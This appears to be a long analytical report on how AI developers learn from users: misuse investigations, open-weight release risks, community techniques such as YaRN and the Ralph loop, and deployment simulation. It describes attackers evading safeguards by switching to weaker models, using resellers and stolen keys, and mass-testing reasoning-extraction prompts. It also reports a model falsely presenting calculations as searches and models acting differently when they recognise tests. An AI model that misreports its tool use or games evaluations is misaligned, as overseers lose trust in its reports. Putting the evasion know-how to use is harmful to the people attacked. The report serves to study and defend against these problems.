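Anthropic's evaluations had already shown Claude's cyber abilities doubling in six months. The company wrote that it had expected attackers to use these abilities, but was struck by how quickly they did so at scale. The attackers had mostly discovered a technique. They used standard security tools, but built their own system that let many copies of Claude work together for days with little supervision. Afterwards Anthropic improved its classifiers and started building a system to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

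### Hacking, weapons and biology in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse over the previous year. Two thirds of them had used AI to make malware and other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out for how well they orchestrate AI rather than for their technical skill. In response, it updated its classifiers and its probes, which look for signs of misuse inside the model. Such an analysis is more useful to a developer than a single striking case because it shows which behaviour to test for.

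The September report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. A Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and to rebuild the malware until they no longer did. A group in Changsha, China, whose members included two undergraduates, had Claude search for software flaws around the clock and found more than a dozen possible new ones in a month. Criminals connected with the ShinyHunters collective went from first access to bulk theft at one software company within hours.

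Anthropic stresses that none of these operations depended on an entirely new kind of attack. But a few people could do more at once than before, which is hard to measure by giving a model one task at a time. The hackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models. That may be because their safeguards work, but Anthropic would also have found nothing if someone had got past the safeguards undetected.

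The weapons cases led to more obvious changes. The group in Yemen used Claude Code in place of software engineers to develop guidance software. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of its requests, and there is no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. Alongside the report, Anthropic developed new tests of how well models help with conventional weapons and with finding people from fragments of information. Successive models have improved steadily on these tests. It is unclear whether the investigations prompted the tests, but they gave the company evidence of real use to compare the tests with. Anthropic has also launched classifiers for weapons development and powerful explosives.

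One researcher spent weeks using Claude for work on bird flu that could have produced a more dangerous strain. Classifiers on stronger models blocked this work, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judges that these models gave mostly clerical help, as it would have expected from their known abilities. But Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on another family of viruses in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and experimental design. The classifiers allowed this because the project aimed to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

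Tests showed that Anthropic's 2025 models were well short of being able to help a skilled person with dangerous biology. The company says it can't give the same assurance about its current models, and concludes that developers should offer the most advanced biological abilities only to users they have vetted. The cases support this, since even a perfect classifier can't determine a scientist's intentions from a technical question.

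### Twelve thousand ways to ask

The clearest user discovery in the September report came from one of Anthropic's competitors. Several Chinese AI companies have been training their models on Claude's answers without permission, a practice Anthropic calls illicit distillation. They especially want the reasoning Claude produces before it answers, which Anthropic tries to keep hidden.

One company sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for getting it to reveal its reasoning. Most failed, and the company used the few that worked in a much larger operation. This was a well-designed elicitation experiment, and Anthropic could see the results because all of it ran on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic doesn't mention whether its staff already knew about the successful techniques. It has since made stolen reasoning less useful by having Claude summarise it, and with Fable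 5.1 it limited how new API accounts can alter the earlier part of a conversation.

Z.ai, another of these companies, gave up on Fable because of its safeguards and switched to Opus 4.6 and a rival American model, which it expected to have weaker safeguards. A developer can learn from such a switch which of its models an experienced attacker considers easiest to misuse.

OpenAI's reports from 2026 contain less about abilities. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers using ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and more like a native speaker's. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a Russian influence operation in Latin America used it to create fake leaked documents, but got much of its research from local employees who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. OpenAI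 already knew that ChatGPT could write fluent messages and convincing documents, but it learned who was using these abilities and for what. It responded mostly with bans. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that it also blocked new registrations in response to a scam network in Cambodia.

### How much the reports prove

Developers choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found, so they can't be used to estimate what most malicious users do. Developers may also benefit from publishing some cases. A report that a spy agency prefers Claude makes the model look powerful, and the accusations of distillation are against Anthropic's competitors. These claims may all be true, but outsiders can't check them without the logs.

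The model's share of the work is also the developer's own estimate. Anthropic derived its figure of 80 to 90 percent for the 2025 espionage case from the speed, number and pattern of requests, but Anthropic gives no formula. In one example from its report, Claude works for one to four hours and a person then spends 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the results. Measured by time, the human share is at most

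10 / (60 + 10) ≈ 0.14

and could be as low as 1 percent. Measured by decisions, it is far larger, because a person approved each move from looking for a weakness to attacking it.

Anthropic's public descriptions have also changed. Jacob Klein, the head of its threat intelligence team, said of the extortion case that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop. Three months later, Anthropic wrote that humans had been "very much still in the loop" in that case, in contrast to the espionage campaign. Both statements can be true if a person gave the orders and Claude carried them out, but someone who read only the first would have overestimated Claude's independence. Anthropic also corrected its first account of the espionage campaign after a day, changing its claim that Claude made thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second".

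The espionage report contains no technical indicators, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, so other security teams couldn't use it to search their own records for the same group, either to protect themselves or to check Anthropic's claims. Anthropic did share information privately with the authorities, partners and victims. Its September 2026 report does list indicators for several of the hacking cases and for a network of fake dating apps.

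Anthropic has a good reason for withholding names in the biology cases: it doesn't claim that the scientists meant harm, and identifying them or their laboratories could endanger them. For the dating apps, it published only details that it believed the operators controlled and that would help others, and sent the rest to Apple and Google. Developers may also worry about showing attackers how to avoid detection, though Anthropic doesn't give this as its reason for leaving the indicators out of the espionage report.

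Misuse that nobody detects is missing from all these reports. A developer could estimate how much there is by comparing two ways of finding it, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, then counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose classifiers find 60 malicious operations in a year, outside tips reveal 20, and 12 operations are in both groups. If the two methods are independent, the classifiers catch about 12 out of 20, or 60 percent, of all operations. The total is then about

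60 × 20 / 12 = 100,

of which the developer knows 68. The true number would probably be higher, since a careless operation is easier to find by either method and a careful one may escape both. OpenAI and Anthropic don't seem to have published the figures needed for this estimate.

### Resold and stolen access

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* attributes the low cost of these attacks largely to freely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Open models and resellers both make it harder for a developer to investigate, because the developer has no logs from people who run a downloaded model, and its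 logs of a reseller's customers are under somebody else's name.

The request for the virus grant that Opus 5 drafted came from such a reseller. More than a dozen unrelated customers were using what looked like one account, and they exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. An investigator who assumed that one person had written them all would have combined several people's interests and skills into a single false profile. If a reseller has a contract for zero data retention, investigators may have no messages to read.

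Attackers are even harder to detect when they use stolen keys, the codes that give a company's software access to a model. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who attacked political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys, and mixed the attack requests with those of the keys' owners. To a developer, this looks like a legitimate customer making slightly more requests than usual, and investigators have to examine an innocent company's traffic to find the intruder's.

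Resale can also confuse a developer about which model has an ability. One group advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model, so anything those customers posted about Claude's abilities would have been about another company's product. The Chinese company Moonshot did the reverse over ten days, forwarding almost 300,000 requests from customers of its own Kimi models to Claude and showing them Claude's answers. Customers who discovered a new ability would have attributed it to Kimi.

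Those customers also lost control of their data. One was analysing surveillance footage of a single person, and another had pasted in several companies' working passwords. Anthropic's investigators learned of both, although the customers did not know they were using Claude and so had no reason to read Anthropic's terms.

Even without a reseller, one developer may see only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models for different steps. The platform for life scientists automatically sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse, so Anthropic's logs could show what the scientists asked for but not the answers they eventually got. Anthropic told the other AI companies affected, which gave them a chance to look for the missing answers in their own logs.

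## Learning what users do with open-weight models

When people download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, the developer has no conversations to investigate, no accounts to ban, and no way to withdraw a faulty version. OpenAI restored the previous GPT-4o for ChatGPT users in about a day, but it couldn't have replaced copies on their own disks. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which describes two open-weight reasoning models, warns that attackers could retrain them and that OpenAI could not then add safeguards or revoke access. OpenAI calls the document a model card rather than a system card because other people will build systems around the models and decide how to keep those systems safe.

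How much use goes unseen depends partly on a model's size. The smaller gpt-oss model needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, so many people can run it at home. Amazon's Ergo, released in December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). Even at 4.25 bits per parameter, the compression OpenAI used for most of gpt-oss, it would take up

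1.1 × 10^12 × 4.25 / 8 ≈ 584 billion bytes,

which is more than seven 80-gigabyte graphics chips can hold. Most individuals will therefore have to use Ergo through a hosting company. The host may keep logs, but it has no general duty to show them to the developer.

### The signals that remain

A developer can still learn something from the traces that people leave in public or with other companies.

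| Signal | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Download counts | Whether interest is growing | Automated systems download the same files again and again |
| Published derivatives | What people retrain the model to do | Few people may use them, and companies keep many private |
| Papers | Techniques, with methods and measurements | They often appear months after the discovery |
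| Forum posts and shared code | Techniques and faults, sometimes within days | People with something to hide don't post |
| Licence enquiries | Which companies plan to use the model, and for what | Permissive licences don't require anyone to get in touch |
| Figures from hosting and routing services | How much people use the model there | They leave out private computers |

Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model. A start-up can serve a million customers from a single download, while a company's 1,000 test servers add 30,000 downloads a month if each fetches the model once a day.

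Figures from routing services are also hard to interpret. Z.ai's Ox Alpha processed 23.2 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in one week of August 2026. That would be about 330,000 people if each ran a coding agent that used 10 million tokens a day, or about 330 million if each only chatted, using 10,000 tokens a day. The model was also free at the time, which probably increased its traffic.

Neither figure can reveal a new technique. For that, a developer has to read what people write and share.

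### How a Reddit post lengthened LLaMA's context window

In June 2023 a Reddit user called bloc97 posted a way to make Meta's LLaMA models process longer texts. LLaMA's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, was about 2,000 tokens, and the models failed on anything much longer.

LLaMA encodes word order with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which works a little like a set of clock hands. Each token has 64 hands, each turning at its own speed from one token to the next. The fastest completes a circle about every six tokens, and the slowest takes about 54,000. The model gets the distance between two tokens by comparing their hands. In a training text of 2,000 tokens, the slowest hand covers only about 4 percent of its circle, so a longer text moves it to angles that did not occur in training.

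Another user, kaiokendev, and a team at Meta had each found a partial solution called position interpolation. To let a model read four times as much text, this method slows every hand to a quarter of its speed. The slowest hand then stays within the range covered in training. But the fastest now turns by 14 degrees per token instead of 57, which makes it harder for the model to tell the order of neighbouring words. bloc97 proposed slowing the slowest hands most and leaving the fastest at its original speed.

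In symbols, hand number d turns by b^(−2d/D) radians per token, where d runs from 0 to 63, D is 128 and the base b is 10,000. To make the window s times as long, bloc97 replaced b with

b′ = b × s^(D/(D−2)).

For s = 4, the new base is about 40,900. The fastest hand keeps its speed, one in the middle turns about half as fast, and the slowest turns exactly a quarter as fast. bloc97 wrote that the change took three lines of code and no further training, and that its formula was worked out over lunch.

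The programmer jxy soon cited the post in *Implement customizable RoPE*, a proposal to add the setting to llama.cpp, a free program for running models on ordinary computers. Users tried the setting and reported their results in the same discussion. One tested ten bases on texts of about 16,000 tokens. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, fell from 6.77 at a base of 57,200 to 5.35 at 70,000, then rose to 5.80 at 120,000. These results are better evidence than most viral posts because they include the settings that did badly. But the tester had merged the model from several others, so the best base for LLaMA itself might have been different. The maintainers added the setting on 15 July.

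By then, a Reddit user called emozilla had already published a version that adjusts s to the length of the text, so short texts keep the original settings. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023) report in *YaRN* that Alibaba used this version in its Qwen 7B model. Their contact addresses begin with "bloc" and "emozilla", so the two Reddit users were apparently Peng and Quesnelle.

It is less clear whether Meta got the idea from Reddit. In *Code Llama*, Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023) describe how Meta raised the base to 1,000,000 for its programming models, which could then handle up to 100,000 tokens. Peng and colleagues identify this as bloc97's method, but Meta's explanation of the change doesn't mention the post. *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2023), also from Meta, states that the Reddit community had "concurrently suggested" the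 idea. So Meta's researchers knew of the post by September 2023, but may have had the same idea independently. They needed such a change because, with the original base, Llama 2 couldn't use more than 4,000 to 6,000 tokens even after extensive training on long texts.

bloc97 had expected further training to make the method work even better. Peng and colleagues found that it then did worse than position interpolation, while Xiong and colleagues found that it did better. The size of the base may explain the difference. To make Llama 2's window eight times as long, bloc97's formula gives a base of about 83,000, but Meta used 500,000. Peng and colleagues themselves note that the formula's s has to be set higher than the intended extension.

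A correction for this weakness first appeared as a proposed code change on GitHub, according to EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models. The correction leaves the fast hands alone, slows the slowest by the full factor and blends the two treatments for those in between. Peng and colleagues combined it with a small adjustment to how sharply the model focuses its attention, and called the result YaRN. They used YaRN to extend a small Llama 2 model from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens in 384 hours of graphics-chip time, compared with 6,400 hours for Code Llama by their count. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell slightly, from 43.8 to 41.7.

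*YaRN* appeared at a leading machine learning conference in 2024, and developers widely adopted it. The survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists at least eight models that use YaRN or bloc97's original method, including DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-3, but it covers only developers who publish their methods. OpenAI used YaRN to give gpt-oss a window of 131,072 tokens. *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context* (2026) still applies the formula by default, raising the base from one million to four million for a window four times as long. *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation* (2026) cites the community's extensions of Llama 2 as some of the strongest practical evidence for its theory of how large the base must be.

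Users could not have made this discovery with ChatGPT, because OpenAI doesn't let them change how its models encode positions. They could only have asked for a longer context window. LLaMA's users could inspect the model, alter it, and publish code that others could run the same day. Meta had no logs of this work, but it could read everything they published.

### Retraining a model before its release

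Attackers won't publish their techniques, so OpenAI tried to find out what they could do with gpt-oss before releasing it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with expert skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They first rewarded the larger gpt-oss model for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none. They then trained it further in biology, by improving its web browsing and having it find errors that OpenAI's o3 model had put into laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles.

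The biology results show why a developer shouldn't test only the version it releases. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After retraining, it scored higher than human experts, who got about 20 percent, though it was still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

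Retraining hardly improved the model's hacking. The retrained model completed none of five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimate that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve three quarters of them. They think needing that many attempts would deter someone who wants to stay hidden on a live system, but might be practical for someone searching open-source code for flaws. If the model were hosted, the host's logs would show these attempts.

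OpenAI also asked outside experts to review its methods. The experts made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 marked as most urgent. As a result, it added a test based on protocols that aren't available online, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers.

OpenAI released gpt-oss partly because other open models were already almost as capable in biology. Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain those models, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss would add to the danger. But this kind of comparison can justify a series of releases that together add a lot of danger. If each new open model beats the best earlier one by 3 points, ten releases add 30 points, although no single increase seems large. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

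Pre-release tests also can't cover techniques that nobody has invented yet. If Meta had tested in early 2023 whether LLaMA could work through a long document, the result would have been out of date by July.

### Staged releases and ways to report problems

A developer can release a model in stages, first through its own API and some weeks later as a download. Between the two, it can study its logs for what people discover by prompting, and it can still decide to keep the weights private. The logs won't reveal much about what people could do by altering the model, since they can't alter it until they have the weights.

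After a model's release, people can send findings to a reporting address, but they have little obligation to do so. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, and Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026) announces the same licence for Mistral Small 4. Apache 2.0 doesn't require users to register or tell the developer what they have built.

Amazon (2026) presents this independence as an advantage, writing in its announcement of Ergo that open weights put customers "in control of their AI" because they can run the model on their own hardware and adapt it with their own data. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that Amazon also offers Ergo through Bedrock, its cloud service. Amazon can therefore measure some of the model's use directly, although the customers who care most about secrecy are the most likely to download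 it. Before Ergo, Amazon stated in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* that it uses incident reports to help identify risks. That could work for downloaded models too, if the people who run them report problems.

In August 2026 Mistral AI released Shieldstral, an open-weight safety classifier that lets users do some of the monitoring themselves and is small enough for many companies to run alongside another model. Companies can use it to catch dangerous requests without sending them to Mistral, but criminals won't run it. Mistral also publishes a register with documentation and retirement dates, which includes an entry for *Mistral Large 3.0*. For an open-weight model, the retirement date is only when Mistral's support ends, because users' copies will keep working.

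Amazon and Mistral have also signed the EU's code of practice, which covers monitoring after release. Chinese developers can collect prompts by offering a free hosted version, as Z.ai did with Ox Alpha.

### Misuse, independent study and privacy

The strongest argument against open weights is that the developer can't see who misuses them. Anthropic could follow the group in Yemen across its rocket tests because the group kept using Claude. If the group had used a downloaded model, no developer could have noticed or stopped it. British officials already attribute part of the rise in AI-driven cyberattacks to cheap open models.

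In return, many more people can study the model. Outside researchers can repeat an experiment like OpenAI's retraining without permission, whereas only the developer and people it authorises can retrain a closed model. OpenAI also avoided training gpt-oss to make its written reasoning look acceptable, hoping that others would study whether such reasoning reveals misbehaviour. Independent researchers may find faults that OpenAI missed or did not want to publicise.

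Users also gain privacy. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers can ask about a patient without sending the record to another company or trusting that company's promises about retention periods or anonymous summaries. Much of this use is harmless, so the developer had no pressing reason to read most of the conversations it can no longer see.

For a model like gpt-oss, the benefits probably outweigh the loss, because OpenAI had good evidence that even a well-funded attacker would gain little from the model. But this depends on the model's abilities, and Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models could reach OpenAI's High level if progress continues at a similar pace. They suggest developing methods that prevent people from retraining a model for certain tasks, and investing in society's defences against biological and cyber threats. Stronger defences would help even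 when no developer knows who the attacker is.

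## Turning a confirmed finding into prompts, guides and training

A developer can learn of a possible finding from a Reddit post, a bounty report, a partner's email or an odd cluster in a usage summary. Before changing a product in response, staff have to find out whether the claim is true, how often the model behaves as described, and whether older models did too.

### Checking a lead

Staff start by running the user's exact prompt on the same model version with the same settings, in a fresh chat with memory switched off. Suppose someone posts that a model solved a hard puzzle, and staff try it 20 times without success. They may want to dismiss the claim, but a model that succeeds with probability p will fail 20 times in a row with probability (1 − p)^20, which stays above 5 percent until p reaches

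1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

The model could therefore still succeed in up to about 14 percent of attempts. To rule out success rates above 1 percent, staff would need to see about 300 failures in a row. Running that many attempts is too much work for most claims, but a 1 percent success rate matters a lot for a mathematical proof or a working cyberattack, because the user needs only one success.

If the claim holds up, staff repeat the test on an older model and try both models with the user's prompt and a plain one. If both models do well with the user's prompt and badly with the plain one, the user has discovered a technique. If only the new model does well, and does so with both prompts, the user has noticed a new ability. Small samples can mislead here too. Suppose the new model succeeds in 6 of 20 tries and the old one in 2 of 20. If the models were equally good, the new one would still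 get at least six of the eight successes about 12 percent of the time.

Staff then turn the finding into a permanent test, with several versions of the request and a fixed way of scoring the answers, and run it on every later model. OpenAI did this with calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 passed off browser calculations as searches. Williams and colleagues gave a grader model fixed instructions for recognising it and found 11 cases per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.2, far fewer than in GPT-5.1, but 35 in GPT-5.4. Without a fixed test, OpenAI could easily have thought the problem was going away.

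### Choosing where to make the change

The cheapest option is a prompting guide. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for its o1, o3 and o4-mini models, lists uses that worked well for customers and for its own staff. These include having a reasoning model plan a job and pass the steps to faster, cheaper models, and having it grade other models' answers. One customer of the testing company Braintrust improved a grader's accuracy score from 0.12 to 0.74, out of 1, by switching from GPT-4o to o1. OpenAI doesn't say whether it repeated the tests behind such results. A guide also helps only the people who read it, and it goes out of date; OpenAI now files this one under "Legacy APIs".

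A hidden system prompt reaches everyone who uses the developer's app, and staff can change it within hours, as OpenAI did when GPT-4o became sycophantic. But a new instruction can have side effects, as Anthropic learned when it told Claude Code to write less. It therefore makes sense to run the permanent tests before and after changing the prompt.

Changing the training data takes longer but also improves the model for API customers, who usually write their own system prompts. Developers can train on users' ratings, or on conversations they have permission to use, but Anthropic has also described a way to do without the conversations. In a video interview that Tamkin and colleagues gave when they published Clio in December 2024, one of them explained that staff look for clusters where Claude often refuses to help. If the topic is clearly harmless, Anthropic hires people to write new training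 examples about it and generates artificial ones. "We're not using the actual conversations", the researcher said. (Since August 2025 Anthropic has also trained on the chats of personal users who allow it.)

This protects users' privacy well, but the people who write the new examples know only the topic, so they have to guess which wording made Claude refuse. They would also miss a technique like the genealogist's way of comparing doubtful letters.

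When the finding is dangerous, the developer may need a new safeguard, such as the classifier Anthropic built after Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's cyber protections. When the model refuses harmless requests, as Clio revealed, the safeguards need loosening instead. A developer should keep two sets of tests for each safeguard, one of dangerous requests and one of similar harmless ones, because improving the results on one can easily worsen them on the other.

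### How Huntley's loop became a command

Sometimes a user's technique becomes a product feature. Around May 2025, the programmer Geoffrey Huntley was frustrated that he had to review a coding agent's work and prompt it again after every error. According to VentureBeat, he wrote a five-line script and named it after Ralph Wiggum, the dim but undeterred boy in *The Simpsons*. Whenever the agent stops, the script restarts it with the same file of instructions.

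In *A Brief History of Ralph* (Dex, 2026), Dexter Horthy recounts how the idea spread. Horthy runs HumanLayer, which makes tools for programming with AI. Huntley presented the loop to about 15 people at a meetup in June 2025 and published it in July, and it went viral at the end of the year. In December, Anthropic released an official Ralph Wiggum plugin for Claude Code. VentureBeat credits the plugin to Boris Cherny.

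OpenAI followed on 30 April 2026 with a /goal command in Codex, its coding tool. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, describes the command as OpenAI's own version of the Ralph loop. The user sets a goal, and Codex keeps working until it judges that it has reached the goal or used up its token budget. The Ralph loop began as a user's script, and OpenAI's version works mainly through two hidden prompts that Codex adds automatically at the end of a turn. Claude Code also has a /goal command, which requires a version released on 11 May, according to Inventive HQ.

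In Claude Code, the user types a condition for Claude to meet, such as all the tests in a folder passing. According to Anthropic's documentation, a small, fast model reads the conversation after each turn and decides whether Claude has met the condition, hasn't met it yet, or never can. If Claude hasn't met it yet, it is told why and keeps working. Using a second model is sensible because an engineer at Anthropic found that agents tend to praise their own work even when it is obviously mediocre. But the second model can't run the tests itself, so it depends on Claude to show the results.

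Anthropic would have had trouble discovering this technique in its Claude Code logs. The script in Huntley's blog post ran Amp, another company's coding tool, and each round of the loop looks like an ordinary coding session. Only someone who noticed the same instructions arriving repeatedly would have recognized the technique.

People also disagree about why the loop works. VentureBeat attributes its success to feeding all of the model's output, including its errors, back into the next round. Horthy thinks the point is to split the work into small pieces and start each with an empty context window. The script he quotes supports him, since it sends only the instruction file, and the agent sees its earlier work in the files it has changed. He was disappointed that Anthropic's plugin continues in the same session instead.

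Anthropic's experiments suggest he was right about some models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish jobs too early as its context window filled up, and restarting it with a fresh context window solved this. But *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Opus 4.5 no longer had the problem, so the restarts had become "dead weight".

The results people report vary a lot. VentureBeat repeats a claim that one developer completed a $50,000 contract for $297 in API costs. Horthy once had one loop write the specifications for a productivity app and another build it. He didn't read either result carefully, and the app was no good. Another loop spent six hours cleaning up a messy codebase. His colleagues mostly liked the result, but it conflicted with other changes and they never merged it. A developer deciding whether to build a technique into its product needs to know about attempts like these as well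 as the $297 contract.

### From "Let's think step by step" to reasoning models

Developers can also train a model to use a technique without being prompted to. Gwern, a writer who has followed GPT-3 since its release, traces step-by-step prompting to July 2020, when early API users and players of the text adventure game AI Dungeon were experimenting with the model. GPT-3 usually got multiplication wrong, but it could get the right answer if users set up a fictional dialogue with a character who worked through the problem step by step.

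Academic groups rediscovered the idea several times. In 2022 Wei and colleagues called it chain-of-thought prompting and gave models a few examples with the steps written out. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that users had to write a new prompt for each kind of task until Kojima and colleagues introduced a version that needed no examples, just the phrase "Let's think step by step". The phrase only worked if the model was good enough. In *Impact of ” ‘Let’s think step by step’ is all you need”?*, a forum discussion of the Kojima paper, someone who tried it on GPT-J, a weaker model, complained that the model just made up three numbers and added them.

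OpenAI later trained its o-series models to reason before they answer. In its guide to them, OpenAI calls the phrase unnecessary and warns that it can sometimes make results worse. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5 system card that if a user typed a similar phrase, "think hard about this", ChatGPT could pass the question to a slower reasoning model. By GPT-5.5, OpenAI was advising people to describe the outcome they wanted and leave out step-by-step instructions unless the exact path mattered. It is hard to say how much of this goes back to the AI Dungeon players, because OpenAI's researchers could have got the idea from the academic papers or come up with it themselves.

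The phrase now helps users much less. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) finds that the phrase gives reasoning models only marginal gains, and that examples with written-out steps make them significantly worse. A report from the Wharton business school found that the value of such prompts varied considerably between models and tasks.

But reasoning can still help a model that gains little from step-by-step prompting. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) tested 36 models and found that many write out their reasoning even when told not to. With step-by-step prompting, the most accurate model gained only 2.7 points over its results when asked to reply directly, but 16 points over its results when the researchers forced it to reply directly. Reasoning still helped this model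 a great deal, but the model did most of it without being asked.

Developers should therefore rerun their tests on each new model without the old techniques. When the Anthropic engineer simplified a system for building whole apps, cutting many parts at once made the results worse and left it unclear which parts had mattered. Removing one at a time worked better. With Opus 4.6, the system no longer needed to divide the work into short stages, but it still needed a separate planning step, because without one the apps had fewer features. *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems* reports that improvements tuned to one model often disappear, or even become harmful, with a newer one. Najt (2026) wrote in March that Huntley's loop script was no longer really necessary because coding agents increasingly keep going until they finish.

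### Who gets the credit

The AI Dungeon players got little credit for step-by-step prompting, which most people know by its academic name, chain-of-thought prompting. Huntley got more credit for his loop, probably because he published it under a memorable name. Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*, the page for the official plugin, still refers to the Ralph Wiggum technique. The documentation for Claude Code's /goal command mentions neither Ralph nor Huntley, although Osmani, in *Practical Loop Engineering*, remembers programmers experimenting with Huntley's loop before such commands existed.

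Crediting users for a technique takes a developer almost no effort and gives people a reason to publish their next one. Release notes could link to the earliest public description that staff know of, so they don't have to decide who had the idea first. If the technique comes from a private conversation, staff should ask the user before naming them. If they found it through a system like Clio, they usually can't ask, because they don't know who the user is.

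### Replaying old conversations through a new model

A permanent test shows whether a known fault has come back. In June 2026 OpenAI announced a broader check called Deployment Simulation, which replays old conversations through an unreleased model. AI graders count how often the new replies contain each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of tools. After the release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real traffic to see how well those counts predicted the model's behaviour.

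Williams and colleagues tested this on about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded business and API customers. The researchers compared the simulation's forecasts with OpenAI's standard tests, which use prompts that have made earlier models misbehave. These tests cover only prohibited content, such as hate and extremism. In 13 cases, the real rate of such content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases, and the standard tests did so in 7.

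This is the source of the "92 percent" in The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. It is a good result, but the simulation had no advantage in the other 14 cases, where the changes were small. It was right in 8 of them, and the standard tests were right in 9. Three of the standard tests' six mistakes on large changes concerned extremist content. The tests had found no such content in any of the models, so they predicted no change. A large sample of ordinary conversations can reveal differences that a short list of difficult prompts misses.

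The simulation also forecasts how often faults will occur. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a fault that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies might be forecast to occur 15 times or about 7. Some forecasts were much worse, notably the one for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4.

A much simpler forecast is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. The simulation did no better than this on GPT-5.4 over all 20 categories. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a developer doesn't know in advance which categories those will be. The researchers registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and replaced the forecasts in April, after the release but before anyone on the team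 had looked at the results.

Models can't easily tell the simulation from real use. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations were tests, it flagged 5.4 percent of real ones, 5.1 percent of simulated ones and at least 98.9 percent of those from standard tests. The simulation's similarity to real use makes its results more believable, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

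Coding agents are harder to simulate because they change files and contact other systems. OpenAI had another model imitate those systems' responses, using 120,000 coding sessions by its employees. At first, a judge comparing a real session with a simulated one mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent, close to the rate expected from guessing, when the imitating model could also consult the original session, the code and past responses.

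Calculator hacking showed up in the simulation only after OpenAI knew about it, but the result suggests that old requests can expose a new fault. Sheahan and Carroll found that GPT-5.1 showed the same behavior at a similar rate when it answered requests from the public WildChat dataset, although none of the original replies from 2023 and 2024 could have contained it.

Outside researchers can therefore run a version of this check themselves. Forecasts from 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models was better about 64 percent of the time. For faults linked to agents and tools, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger than for other faults. WildChat contains few requests involving agents or tools because people in 2023 were mostly just chatting.

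OpenAI's own data has a milder form of the same problem, because it contains only what people tried with older models. Users stop asking for things that don't work, and start again once they hear that a new model can do them. Suppose, with invented figures, that one conversation in 100,000 involves a task the old model nearly always fails at, rising to one in 1,000 after users discover that the new model can do it. A simulation of 300,000 conversations will contain about three examples of the task, while 300,000 conversations after the release will contain about 300. The simulation also generates only one reply per conversation, so it would miss a technique like Ernest Ryu's, which took three evenings.

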